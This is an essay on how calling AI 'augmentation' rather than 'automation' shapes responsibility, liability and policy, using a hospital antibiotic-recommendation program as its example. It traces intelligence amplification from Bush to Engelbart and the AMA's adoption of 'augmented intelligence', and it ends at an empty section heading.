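# How the augmentation versus automation framing shapes responsibility and AI policy

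## What it means to say that AI augments people

To augment a person with a machine is to extend what the person can do while keeping them involved in the task. To automate a task is to have a machine do what a person did or would otherwise do. Engineers drew this contrast in the 1950s and 1960s under the name intelligence amplification. It now appears in medicine, labor economics, company marketing and law, nearly always with the preference that AI should augment people rather than replace them. It is hard to say what this preference commits anyone to, because the same program in the same hospital can often be described either way. A system's framing is the words and category someone uses to present it, as distinct from what the system does. Framing can affect who is held responsible for a mistake and which rules apply.

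Suppose a doctor admits a patient with a suspected infection to a hospital that uses a program for prescribing antibiotics. The program reads the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and shows one drug with an "accept" button beside it. The doctor clicks it, and the order goes to the pharmacy.

Such programs exist. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, gives the example of software that recommends one specific antibiotic, from just these inputs, for a professional to consider. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, describe the wider pattern as the standard model of medical AI, in which the clinician either accepts the recommendation as it stands or replaces it with her own decision.

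### One click, two descriptions

On one account, a program that recommends antibiotics augments the doctor because she still makes the decision, only faster. She has seen the patient, and *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making*, a study of antibiotic prescribing, starts from the premise that people often have context-specific information that a prediction algorithm cannot easily use. Doctors do sometimes reject the recommendations. In interviews for *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*, a German pilot, one doctor dismissed the proposed drug as "a very far-fetched suggestion" for a patient who had just arrived at the hospital.

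On the other account it is automation, because the program had chosen the drug before the doctor looked, and she signed. The screen and the click are the same in both accounts. The accounts differ in whether she would have noticed and refused a bad proposal, and whether she would have prescribed something else without the program. She might well have prescribed something else. For *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists*, researchers in Lima gave 194 physicians real cases of urinary infection with laboratory results and compared their choices with the regimens of a commercial program. The physicians' first choice matched the program's in 50.9% of evaluations. If those physicians accepted every proposal on the ward, the program would be changing the treatment in about half of the cases. But the survey did not measure how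 often doctors would have kept to their own choice after seeing the program's proposal.

### Four uses of the claim

The phrase "AI augments people" can be a description of what happens in a task, a statement of the builders' aim, a promise to workers about their jobs, or the name of a legal category.

As a description, "AI augments people" means that people stay in the task and do it better with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews trials that compared clinicians with and without AI help. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance, while the model alone scored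 92%. Clinicians stayed in the task in both trials, but only the screening trial showed that they did better with AI.

Counts of how people use AI measure how the person and the system divide the work. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) sorted uses of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Where businesses had built Claude into their own software, 77% of transcripts showed automation and 12% augmentation; in conversations on the Claude.ai website, the split was nearly even. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) drew on 3,364 interaction patterns from the same index and put augmentation at 78.7%, most of it either learning or rounds of feedback in which a person refines the output. It concluded that people overwhelmingly use AI to enhance human work. Both counts may miss what a person does outside the transcript. If the hospital program calls a model through the business interface, the transcript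 records a complete handover in which patient data goes in and the name of a drug comes out. The doctor's click happens afterwards in other software, so it isn't counted.

Augmentation can be a design goal. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) offers a five-step Human Agency Scale, from tasks that an AI agent handles entirely on its own (H1) to tasks it cannot do without continuous human involvement (H5). H1 and H2 suit automation, and H3 to H5 suit augmentation. The antibiotic program is hard to place on this scale. It needs only one click, and such minimal human input points to H2. But the order cannot go out without that click, and an agent that requires human input to complete the task belongs at H4.

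Some tools are designed to leave the decision to the user. *Usability and Usefulness of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support Software* (Herter, Khuc and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of users of one such tool, for urinary infections in Dutch general practices. The user entered the patient's characteristics and saw a bar chart of expected outcomes for each relevant treatment, next to the national guideline. The tool did not recommend a single drug, so the user had to choose one. Of those who answered, 52% agreed that it supported their decisions. But a doctor in a hurry can still choose the treatment with the tallest bar every time, so the design does not determine how people will use the tool. *Participatory AI* (2025), which reports interviews with 30 practitioners and prototype tests with pairs of designers, concludes that the boundaries of augmentation are "negotiated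 in use, not predetermined by design".

Telling workers that AI will augment them is a promise about headcount, pay and bargaining power, which can't be judged from a single prescription. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's warning of a "Turing trap", in which workers lose bargaining power as machines become better substitutes for human labor, and come to depend on those who control the technology. A hospital that tells its doctors AI will augment them is telling them, among other things, that they are not in that trap.

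Finally, in law, the claim that AI augments people describes software that is exempt from some duties because a person makes the decision. The FDA distinguishes software that informs a professional's judgment from software whose purpose is to "replace or direct" it. That purpose depends largely on how the developer designs and labels the product, and may differ from how clinicians use it.

The antibiotic program can augment doctors in any one of the four senses but not in another. If the doctors on a night shift accept every proposal unread, the description is false, though the builders' goal may still be sincere and the legal category unchanged. If the doctors instead weigh every proposal, catch the bad ones and treat patients twice as fast, the description is true, but the hospital may decide it needs fewer doctors, which breaks the promise. If a union wins a guarantee that no doctor will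 lose her job, the promise is kept, but the description is still false if the doctors only click to accept proposals. The legal category can also change while the doctor's part in choosing the drug stays the same. According to the FDA, the agency would continue to oversee the program as a medical device if it also analyzed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

### Delegation and the human in the loop

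Delegation means handing a decision to another agent, whose output then determines the outcome in practice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation more narrowly, as the assignment of authority and responsibility along with the task, including accountability for the result. By that standard, a hospital has delegated nothing to its program if its policy leaves the final decision with the doctor. The first definition is more useful here because it covers the case in dispute, where the doctor keeps formal authority but the program's output determines which drug is chosen.

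Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, define the automation of decisions as delegation from a human being, who can be accountable, to a designed form of information processing. Ideally, everything the machine does serves the person's goal as she intended, and she remains fully responsible for it. They contrast this with a human-resources employee who rates job applicants with software that scans their CVs. She has had little training in its limits, management pushes her to use it, and she has no time to judge the candidates herself. They name three ways in which delegation falls short of the ideal: an organization may spread responsibility over many people, someone else may impose goals that are not the user's, and the user may accept the output because she does not understand the system. All three could easily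 occur in the antibiotic case. Management might make the program the default, the vendor might tune it to the hospital's drug budget, and the doctor might not be told that it does worse for some groups of patients.

A human is in the loop when a person must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes this role in causal terms. The person in the loop is a gate, because the process yields no decision without their contribution. A person "on the loop" is a switch, who can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. A doctor who must press an accept button before the pharmacy fills an order is a gate. If the pharmacy filled the order after ten minutes unless she objected, she would be a switch.

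Neither position guarantees that she is thinking about the patient. Baum and Laux point out that someone who must click "approve" for every decision, but does so without real judgment, is in the loop yet oversees nothing. Decisions can therefore be delegated to a system even with a human in the loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop" for this reason in *Humanwashing*, a title modeled on "greenwashing". They argue that the metaphor came from robot control, where information flows in from sensors and commands flow back out, and that decision systems have no such return path. They ask whether the human affects the decision, and whether anyone has shown that she does.

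### Three senses of responsibility

Suppose the drug harms the patient, who is allergic to it, and the allergy appears only in a referral letter that the program does not read. Asking whether the doctor is responsible involves at least three questions.

Causal responsibility is the share of an outcome that a person's own contribution actually determined. No drug would have gone out without the doctor's click, so she was necessary to the harm, but that alone does not make her share large. If she would have accepted any drug on the screen, the people who built the program and chose its inputs did far more than she did to determine which drug went out. If she had the letter and clicked anyway, her share is large.

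Blame is the judgment by others that someone is at fault. The family, the ward staff and a disciplinary board may all blame the doctor, whose name is on the order, without finding out how much of the decision was hers.

Liability is the legal duty to pay or bear a sanction for a harm. In England, as Lawton and colleagues explain, a patient's easiest route is to sue the clinician for negligence, in which case the hospital pays as her employer. Suing the software company is harder, because the patient must identify and prove a defect in the product. So the software's builders could be mostly responsible for causing the harm, while the clinician gets most of the blame and the hospital pays for it.

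### Three claims against the framing

Critics of the augmentation framing make three claims, each of which breaks into premises that evidence can support or undermine.

**The framing hides delegation.**

1. To say that a program augments a doctor is to imply that the doctor makes the decision.
2. In some uses the doctor accepts whatever the program proposes, so the program's output settles the treatment.
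3. Patients, managers and regulators who hear the word "augment" do not go on to check whether this is happening.
4. So the word keeps out of sight a decision that people have in fact handed to a machine.

The implication in the first premise is common in the literature. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), for example, presents human-in-the-loop arrangements as ensuring that AI augments human expertise and does not replace it, though it warns that merely inserting a human may open new gaps in responsibility. On the second premise, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds a possibility less obvious than rubber-stamping, in which an operator may stay formally responsible for the decision while the system shifts her attention and confidence, and with them her judgment. The third premise, about the audience, is the easiest to assume without proof.

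**The framing shifts blame to users.**

1. People blame whoever they take to have made a bad decision.
2. The framing presents the doctor as the one who decides, however small her causal share.
3. Vendors and hospital managers often had more influence over the error than she had.
4. So the framing moves blame from people with more causal responsibility to a person with less.

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that describing AI as augmenting people lets institutions promote an algorithm's strengths and then play down its role when it is criticized. The Austrian employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as a "second opinion" subject to human review. The weakest part of the argument is the claim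 that this framing moves blame onto the person using the AI. A doctor is responsible for the prescriptions she signs whether or not she uses a program, so a critic has to show that the framing adds to the blame she would have received anyway.

**The framing weakens safety rules.**

1. Regulators place lighter duties on software that supports a person's decision than on software that makes the decision.
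2. Whether a product counts as support depends on its stated purpose or on the formal presence of a person, more than on what happens in use.
3. A person who approves outputs as a matter of routine catches few of the errors that the heavier duties exist to prevent.
4. So software that in practice decides can reach patients without the checks meant for it.

Green examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms and found that 20 restricted only "solely" automated decisions, a limit that an agency can technically avoid by adding any nominal human involvement. In medicine, Lawton and colleagues say that positioning a system as clinical support makes it cheaper and quicker to bring to market. But some rules are stricter. Seven of Green's documents require "meaningful" human input, though none defines it, and the FDA exempts support software only if it is meant to let the professional independently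 review the basis of a recommendation.

The claims can be true or false independently of one another. For example, a hospital could publish accurate figures on how often its doctors override the program and still discipline the doctor when a patient is harmed.

### The case for the framing

Defenders can reply that telling a team to augment doctors, rather than just to build something accurate, gives it a reason to build the Dutch bar chart instead of the accept button and to test whether doctors do better with the chart. This reply depends on treating augmentation as a goal that a product can fail to meet. Pursuing that goal may also mean accepting worse performance, since doctors who used the model in the GPT-4 trial scored well below the model working alone.

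The framing also keeps a named person answerable. Sánchez writes that an identified, licensed clinician is accountable for unassisted clinical reasoning, whereas accountability for algorithmic decision support is spread over developers, deployers and users. Insisting that the doctor decides is one way to prevent this, and it gives the patient someone to question. For Loi and Spielkamp, however, answerability includes being able to give the reasons behind a decision. A doctor who can truthfully say only that the program proposed the drug has not told the patient why she received it.

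Brynjolfsson's warning matters because augmentation, if it keeps workers necessary, also preserves their bargaining power. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* calls the distinction between automation and augmentation "conceptually vague, empirically undertested" and only weakly justified by economic history. It suggests questioning the economic model that concentrates the wealth from automation, and asks why people contest the automation of white-collar work while often accepting it for blue-collar work. A hospital that replaced its porters with robots but kept all its doctors could accurately tell the doctors that AI was there to augment them.

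## Intelligence amplification from the 1940s to the 1990s

The promise that hospitals now make to doctors was first made to scientists and engineers, who had too much to read and too much arithmetic to do. Between 1945 and 1962, four writers described machines that would extend a person's thinking. They all expected people to solve harder problems with these machines than without them, but they differed over which part of the thinking would stay with the person, and for how long.

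### Bush's desk

Vannevar Bush, an engineer, coordinated the work of some 6,000 American scientists during the Second World War. In *As We May Think* (1945), he complained that researchers no longer had time to read their colleagues' findings, let alone remember them. He proposed the memex, an imaginary desk with a microfilm library inside and screens on top. Its main feature was a way to link documents. The user put two items side by side and tapped a key, and could then call up either one from the other. A chain of links made a "trail". Someone curious about why the short Turkish bow beat the English long bow in the Crusades might link an encyclopedia article to a history, branch off into textbooks on elasticity, add a page of their own, and years later copy the whole trail for a friend's memex.

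One of the users Bush imagined for the memex was a physician who, puzzled by a patient's reactions, calls up the trail from an earlier, similar case and runs through comparable case histories, with links to the relevant anatomy. The memex only fetches cases and leaves the physician to decide what they mean, whereas the antibiotic program with its accept button names a drug. Nobody built a memex, so nobody knows whether a hurried physician would have copied the treatment from the first case on the trail.

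Bush reserved creative thought for people. "For mature thought there is no mechanical substitute," he wrote, but he considered repetitive thought fit for machines. He counted arithmetic, formal logic and any reasoning that runs "along an accepted groove" as repetitive. A mathematician contributed intuitive judgment about which procedure to use, and could hand over the rest as confidently as a driver leaves the propulsion of his car to the engine. By this rule a machine could take over much of a doctor's work, such as prescribing for a routine infection from a national guideline.

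### Ashby's measure of selection

In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), proposed that intelligence could be amplified much as a crane amplifies strength. He argued that solving a problem is largely, and perhaps entirely, a matter of selection. To work out how many apples John has in his sack, for example, the solver has to select one number from all the possible ones. In Ashby's view, intelligence tests also mostly measure a candidate's power to select appropriately.

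Selection is measured in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits. Someone who has narrowed the pack by two bits and then by three still needs about 0.7 of a bit from some source to identify the card.

Amplification works by using some selection to build a machine that then selects many times over. Suppose that keeping a water bath at a fixed temperature takes 100 corrections a day, each a one-bit choice between up and down. Over a year that comes to 36,500 bits. A person who can make a thermostat with 1,000 bits of selection has multiplied their effort by about 36. Ashby insisted that the extra selection does not come from nothing. Just as a crane driver lifts a load with energy from coal, the owner of the thermostat draws on selection supplied by the surroundings and by whoever designed the parts.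 In Ashby's most extreme example, a man troubled by fluctuating mains voltage picks a stabilizer from a manufacturer's catalogue of three items. That single choice gives him a year of steady voltage, but Ashby granted that his dependence on the manufacturer is blatant.

Ashby wanted designers to keep this borrowing in mind, but he wanted users to forget it and think of themselves as workmen with power tools. The designer's view is more useful for questions of responsibility. Suppose 32 antibiotic regimens are equally plausible for a patient, so that choosing one takes five bits of information. A doctor who can only accept or reject a single proposal supplies at most one of those bits, and a doctor who accepts every proposal supplies none, because her approval rules nothing out. The number of bits a doctor supplies is a rough measure of her causal responsibility.

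Bits measure how many alternatives someone has eliminated, but not how much harm those alternatives would have done. Ashby described how one part of a system can select by veto, rejecting one state after another until an acceptable one turns up. A doctor who refuses one proposal in a hundred adds few bits over a year, but a single refusal may have saved a patient.

He closed by speculating far beyond tools for an individual, asking whether people could use their present powers to build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" that would deal with the ills of society.

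### Licklider's working day

In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded what he did during what he considered his working hours. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He looked things up, plotted graphs, and told an assistant how to plot others. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise. Each experimenter had measured the noise differently, so he spent several hours converting their figures and a few seconds seeing the answer. He was also somewhat embarrassed to notice that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

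In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) estimated that about 85 percent of his thinking time went to getting into a position to think. He was his own only subject, knew the sample was inadequate, and kept a less detailed record than he had planned because record-keeping was becoming his main activity. But the finding suggested a division of labor. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work between decisions. People would also handle the rare situations that no programmer had foreseen, which he thought were together too common to neglect.

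Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes partners that need each other, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. He contrasted it with two other arrangements. In "mechanically extended man", a phrase he borrowed, the person supplies all the direction and the machine only extends the person's reach or senses. In a "humanly extended machine", designers tried to automate the whole job and fell short, so the operators do the tasks that couldn't feasibly be automated. Such operators, he wrote, "are there more to help than to be helped." A hospital could have a human in the loop under any of these arrangements. A doctor who is at the screen only because the program can't yet read a referral letter is closer to the operator of an unfinished automatic system than to a partner.

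Licklider expected that in many tasks nobody would be able to separate the person's contribution from the computer's. His example was a decision in which both draw on precedents and the computer then suggests a course of action that agrees with the man's own intuition. He added that the computers of SAGE, the American air defense system, already suggested courses of action. The same difficulty arises in hospitals. In the Lima survey, the physicians' first choice matched the program's about half the time. When a doctor accepts the program's proposal, the hospital's records don't show whether she had reached it herself or had given up a choice of her own.

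Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. To avoid arguing with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines would one day do most of the thinking by themselves. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be ten or 500. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", which left open whether they would do so later. The period of symbiosis may already have been ending for one task, diagnosis, when GPT-4 alone scored far above the doctors using it in a trial. Licklider's case for augmentation was a forecast about a stage of technology, so anyone who cites him in support of keeping people in charge permanently has to supply that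 argument separately.

### Engelbart's unit of analysis

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote the most systematic of the four proposals under a contract with the Air Force. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Engelbart gave the example of an architect working at a screen, who enters the slope of a site, draws an excavation, adds walls, and views the result from any angle. The computer, which Engelbart called the architect's "clerk", works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

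His main theoretical move was to change what engineers should try to improve. The unit was neither the computer nor the person, but a trained human being together with three kinds of aid:

- **Language:** the concepts into which a person divides the world, and the symbols attached to them.
- **Artifacts:** physical objects for handling materials or symbols, computers included.
- **Methodology:** the procedures and strategies by which a person organizes the work.

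Engelbart abbreviated this unit as the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. He treated it as a whole because a change in one element alters the use of the others. He imagined a typewriter with a stylus that could copy any printed line into a new draft. Easier copying would let a writer put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, which would in turn make more complicated working methods practical. He also tested a worse tool by tying a pencil to a brick, which made writing slower, larger and more tiring. He reasoned that a culture equipped only with brick pencils would have kept different records and formed different concepts. The test showed only that clumsy tools make writing harder, and Engelbart himself called the rest a hypothesis.

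This choice of unit means that a program's accuracy score alone doesn't show whether it augments its users. The same program could improve prescribing in a hospital that trains its doctors and leaves them time to disagree with it, and worsen prescribing in a hospital that doesn't.

The term "intelligence amplifier", which Engelbart credited to Ashby, came up as a joke during the project. Engelbart first rejected it, then accepted it on condition that nobody took it to mean raising a person's native intelligence. He wrote that the amplified intelligence belonged to the resulting system.

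### Dividing tasks between people and machines

Engineers who designed cockpits and control rooms asked the narrower question of which tasks to give to people and which to machines. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report for the US Air Navigation Development Board, *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (Fitts, 1951), which includes a list that engineers still know by his name. In outline, people do better at noticing faint signals, recognizing patterns, improvising and exercising judgment, while machines do better at speed, force, repetition and calculation. The designer gives each task to whichever does it better. Licklider made the same kind of comparison when he called people flexible but "noisy, narrow-band devices" and computers fast, accurate and single-minded. Later engineers developed scales that grade how much of a task the machine does,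 known as levels of automation.

A list of this kind defines the person's role by what machines do badly. As machines improve, they take over more tasks and the operator keeps the remainder, which is how Licklider's humanly extended machines came about. Pattern recognition was on the human side in 1951, but in the Swedish screening trial a program has since helped radiologists find more cancers. Engelbart instead began with what people were trying to accomplish and asked what they could do with new tools and methods. This included things that neither people nor machines could do before, which a comparison of present abilities leaves out.

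In 1988, Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, distinguished between two effects of computerizing work. A company can use the technology to automate, so that the same work takes less human skill and effort. But the same equipment also records what is happening in the process, which Zuboff called "informating". This distinction does not depend on whether people or machines are better at a task. In the paper mills she studied, workers who used to judge the pulp by touch and smell moved to control rooms and read figures on screens. Whether they became more capable there depended largely on whether managers taught them to interpret the data and let them act on it. Managers who drew authority from knowing more than their staff had a reason not to do this.

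For the hospital, her distinction shifts attention from the program to how the hospital uses the information the program produces. A log of every proposal, override and outcome could teach doctors where the program goes wrong. Managers could instead keep the log to themselves and use it to rank doctors by how often they accept the program's proposals.

### Were there two camps?

The early decades of this history fit poorly with the popular account of two rival camps, in which artificial intelligence researchers wanted to replace people and intelligence amplification researchers wanted to help them.

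Research on intelligence amplification and artificial intelligence shared a funder. The Information Processing Techniques Office, part of the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, opened in 1962 as a step toward a flexible military command and control system. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, describes how Licklider, its first director, set its research agenda and emphasized time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. The office went on to fund Engelbart's laboratory and artificial intelligence groups at MIT and Stanford. Shared funding does not prove shared aims, since a funder can back rivals, but it makes the two programs hard to describe as separate movements.

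Ideas about intelligence amplification and artificial intelligence overlapped. Licklider proposed to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts" for artificial intelligence, counting himself among them. Ashby hoped for regulators that would exceed human capacity. Engelbart thought that people had in a real sense been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries by building up language and tools.

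Tools for augmentation also eliminated some people's jobs. Bush remarked that a machine for selecting records by voice would "certainly beat the usual file clerk". The 85 percent of his time that Licklider wanted to hand to a computer included time spent instructing an assistant, and he did not ask what would become of the assistant. Engelbart called the computer a "clerk". Word processors, which do what Engelbart's imaginary typewriter was meant to do, later emptied the typing pools, and computer-aided design did much the same to the people who traced architects' drawings. Whether a machine augments or automates therefore depends on whose task one considers, and the same machine can augment an architect's work while automating a tracer's.

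By the 1990s, however, human-computer interaction and artificial intelligence were separate communities with different conferences and different ideas of success. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, measured how long users took to learn a task, how fast they worked and how many errors they made. Artificial intelligence researchers were more likely to ask what the program could do by itself. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), a debate the two held twice that year, illustrates the gap. Ben Shneiderman, who ran a human-computer interaction laboratory at the University of Maryland, reported a leading AI researcher's remark that thirty years of work on automated planning had largely gone to waste because nobody attended to the user interface. Users liked the systems but wanted to change the parameters, and the designers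 had provided no way to do so. Shneiderman also complained that the organizers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents as a topic.

Both stories come from one side of a debate, and the first is secondhand. Pattie Maes argued the other side, but her views don't fit neatly into an opposing camp. She had worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, but she said that most commercially successful agents owed little to traditional AI techniques, and she agreed that an agent needs a good interface.

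### Who answers for errors

The early texts say little about who is responsible for errors. Bush treated mistakes as a matter of reliability and expected a machine for formal logic to make no more of them than a keyboard adding machine, which would leave little question of fault to settle. Licklider made people the judges of the computer's contributions. This suggests that they would answer for the result, but he did not say so, and he thought that in many operations nobody could tell the human and computer contributions apart. Engelbart wrote that the whole H-LAM/T system performs the process. This is a sensible way to study capability, but it does not help a disciplinary board, which can suspend only the doctor even when a program and a ward routine also shaped the decision.

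By contrast, Shneiderman opened the debate by calling responsibility its central issue. He was defending direct manipulation, his own term for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. One of his examples plotted about 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials settled their treatment plans. The lines of dots that he first took for a bug were groups of young people arrested in drug raids on a single day in one county. He argued that no one could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that a person might see. ACM (1997), the computing society that announced the second debate, summarized his side as holding that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

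Maes defended software agents, programs that learn users' interests and act for them while they do something else. Her laboratory had built one that sold secondhand goods. The owner of a CD could tell it to ask $12, accept no less than $9, sell within two months and drop the price only near the end, and the agent would haggle with buyers. She argued that ordinary users had little training and faced a World Wide Web too large and disorderly to display on a screen, so they would have to delegate, as overloaded managers do. She accepted that they would lose control over details, as a car owner does with a mechanic, but said they should understand what the agent does and be able to take over when they want to.

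A questioner asked how either position applied to medical systems and cockpits, where users make mistakes and time is short. Maes replied that she had deliberately worked on applications in which errors would do little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that are always right. Shneiderman said that in an emergency people can do only what they have rehearsed. He added that people switch off an automatic system if they are unsure how it will behave, even when it might have helped. He therefore called for predictable interfaces, thorough testing and thorough training. The doctor's antibiotic program is not the kind of application Maes had in mind, and it meets Shneiderman's conditions only if someone has thoroughly tested it and trained the doctor to use it.

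Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less about responsibility than their roles as opponents required. Shneiderman objected to the vocabulary of "intelligent, autonomous agents" because it led journalists to write as if the computer were responsible, when programmers or operators cause computer failures. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, since they have delegated tasks to software that runs on their behalf, but she didn't see why the problem was specific to agents.

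Her reasoning works for the owner of the CD, who chose the agent, set the limits and keeps the money. It works less well for the doctor, because the hospital bought the program and the vendor chose its inputs. Shneiderman claimed that good displays give users "the feeling of being in control and therefore they can be responsible", but a doctor who has an accept button may feel in control of a choice that the program has already made. He feared that talk of autonomous machines would let people escape blame, whereas today's critics fear that talk of augmented people will load blame onto them. Both could be right if the wording shifts blame toward whichever party it presents as the one who acts.

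In a note printed beside the transcript, Shneiderman told a story that complicates his own rule about programmers and operators. During the second debate, Maes had suggested that his autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was taking pictures with it at the time, and almost all of them came out blurred because the camera focused on the center of the frame, where there was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the responsibility himself for giving the photographer too little instruction. He thought part might belong to the photographer, as the direct user, and part perhaps to the manufacturer, whose design gave no adequate feedback. In the antibiotic case, the hospital would bear the share that Shneiderman took.

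## How medicine adopted the term "augmented intelligence"

Doctors' organizations adopted the language of augmentation about twenty years after Shneiderman and Maes debated software agents. They took it partly from IBM, which was selling software to hospitals.

### IBM's word

In 2016 IBM was promoting Watson, its system for analyzing text and data, as an aid to clinical decisions. In *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems*, Banavar explained on IBM's behalf why it avoided the usual name for such products. He wrote that IBM was "guided by the term 'augmented intelligence'" because it built systems to extend human expertise, not to replicate human intelligence. He added that perhaps the biggest obstacle to calming public anxiety about AI was "semantic". Someone could test the first reason by watching what happens to the people who use the product, but calming the public would be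 just as good a reason to use the term if the product replaced them.

IBM made the idea a company principle in 2017. "We say cognitive, not AI, because we are augmenting intelligence," its chief executive Ginni Rometty said, according to TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI, from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*. She promised "a symbiotic relationship" between people and machines. Licklider had the same idea, but he forecast that the relationship would end. IBM's current principles give the purpose of AI as "to augment, not replace, human intelligence", and on the same page the company rejects taxes on automation as a substitute for investment in workers' skills.

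In *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI*, IBM's Responsible Technology Board also writes that AI of this kind "maintains human responsibility for decisions, even when supported by an AI system". None of the five practices it recommends concerns the vendor's liability. If a hospital bought its antibiotic program on this principle, the doctor would be responsible for the prescription, but the vendor's responsibility would remain unclear.

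### The AMA's reasons

The American Medical Association (AMA) is the largest organization of physicians in the United States. In November 2017 its seven councils met together with experts from IBM Watson and from the Human Diagnosis Project, which combines doctors' opinions on difficult cases with machine learning. In June 2018 its House of Delegates, where state associations and specialty societies vote, adopted the AMA's first policy on AI. Under the policy, AI systems should be transparent and clinically validated, and their developers should address bias. The policy also committed the AMA to exploring questions of liability.

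The report behind the policy gave two reasons for using "augmented intelligence". The AMA's letter to the National Science Foundation reproduces it in full (Madara, 2018, *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*). First, the AMA's trustees thought the term more appropriate in health care because it reflects what clinicians can do when they work with these methods. Second, they distinguished general AI, which would match people across every kind of thinking, from narrow AI, which handles one application. Three experts had told Congress that general AI was decades away, so the trustees concluded that existing tools were "better characterized as narrow AI that augments human intelligence". They supported this with IBM's distinction between enhancing expertise and replicating intelligence, credited only to "a technology company".

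The second argument is incomplete because a narrow program can do all of a narrow job. Two months earlier, the FDA had authorized one such program, IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. A staff member in a primary care clinic uploads the images, and the program recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in twelve months. No specialist interprets the images. Yet an AMA council wrote in *A Primer on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence* (AMA, 2018), which it presented at the same June meeting, that "current algorithms do not result in autonomous decisions". The council defined augmented intelligence as a way of thinking about AI that focuses on AI's "assistive role". It listed an "uncertain long term employment outlook for health care professionals" among the challenges for the profession.

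A year later, the trustees discussed IDx-DR at length and kept the term "augmented intelligence". In *Augmented Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (AMA, 2019), they argued that it suits systems "whether assistive or fully autonomous", since both kinds are meant to coexist with human decision-making. They added that "key technology companies" had come to prefer the term, citing two articles, both about IBM.

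"Augmented intelligence" began as a name for AI's assistive role but came to cover software that diagnoses without a specialist. A patient who hears the term can't tell from it whether a doctor made the diagnosis, which gives some support to the claim that the framing hides delegation. That support is limited because the trustees openly distinguished assistive from autonomous systems and made developers' liability depend on the difference.

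### From preferred term to policy

In June 2024 the delegates considered a resolution to make "augmented intelligence" the preferred term, on the ground that these tools should support physicians' decisions, not make them. According to MDedge's *AMA Wrestles With AI But Acts on Prior Authorization, Other Concerns*, they debated it together with a resolution on insurers and a long trustees' report, reached no consensus, and postponed the decisions until November. Most of the objections MDedge reported were to the trustees' report, not the term. Some members asked what counts as an AI-powered service. Christopher Libby, an emergency physician, doubted that doctors could tell patients about algorithms they couldn't identify in their own record systems. His objection also weakens the case for the term, since a doctor can't weigh a recommendation if she doesn't know that an algorithm shaped it.

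The AMA kept using the term. It titled its November 2024 principles *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, and the policy that followed has a heading for "generative augmented intelligence", meaning tools such as chatbots.

In June 2026, after physicians' use of AI had more than doubled in three years, AMA delegates adopted the principle that AI should serve as "an assistive tool" and not as an autonomous decision-maker. The new policies oppose replacing physician review with autonomous or semiautonomous systems when insurers decide what to cover. They also call for insurers to disclose the clinical logic behind a refusal, and for new audits whenever a model, its training data or the relevant guidelines change significantly. A resolution quoted in Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026) directs the AMA to seek laws under which AI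 tools work "at the direction of the treating physician" and to study how autonomous systems might be regulated and licensed. Studying regulation and licensing is a sensible precaution, since Utah already lets a company's AI renew prescriptions in a pilot.

The AMA first used "augmented intelligence" as a term that covered autonomous software, then adopted a policy against letting software decide. Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage* noted that the AMA still uses the term to refer to AI.

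### The AMA's liability clauses

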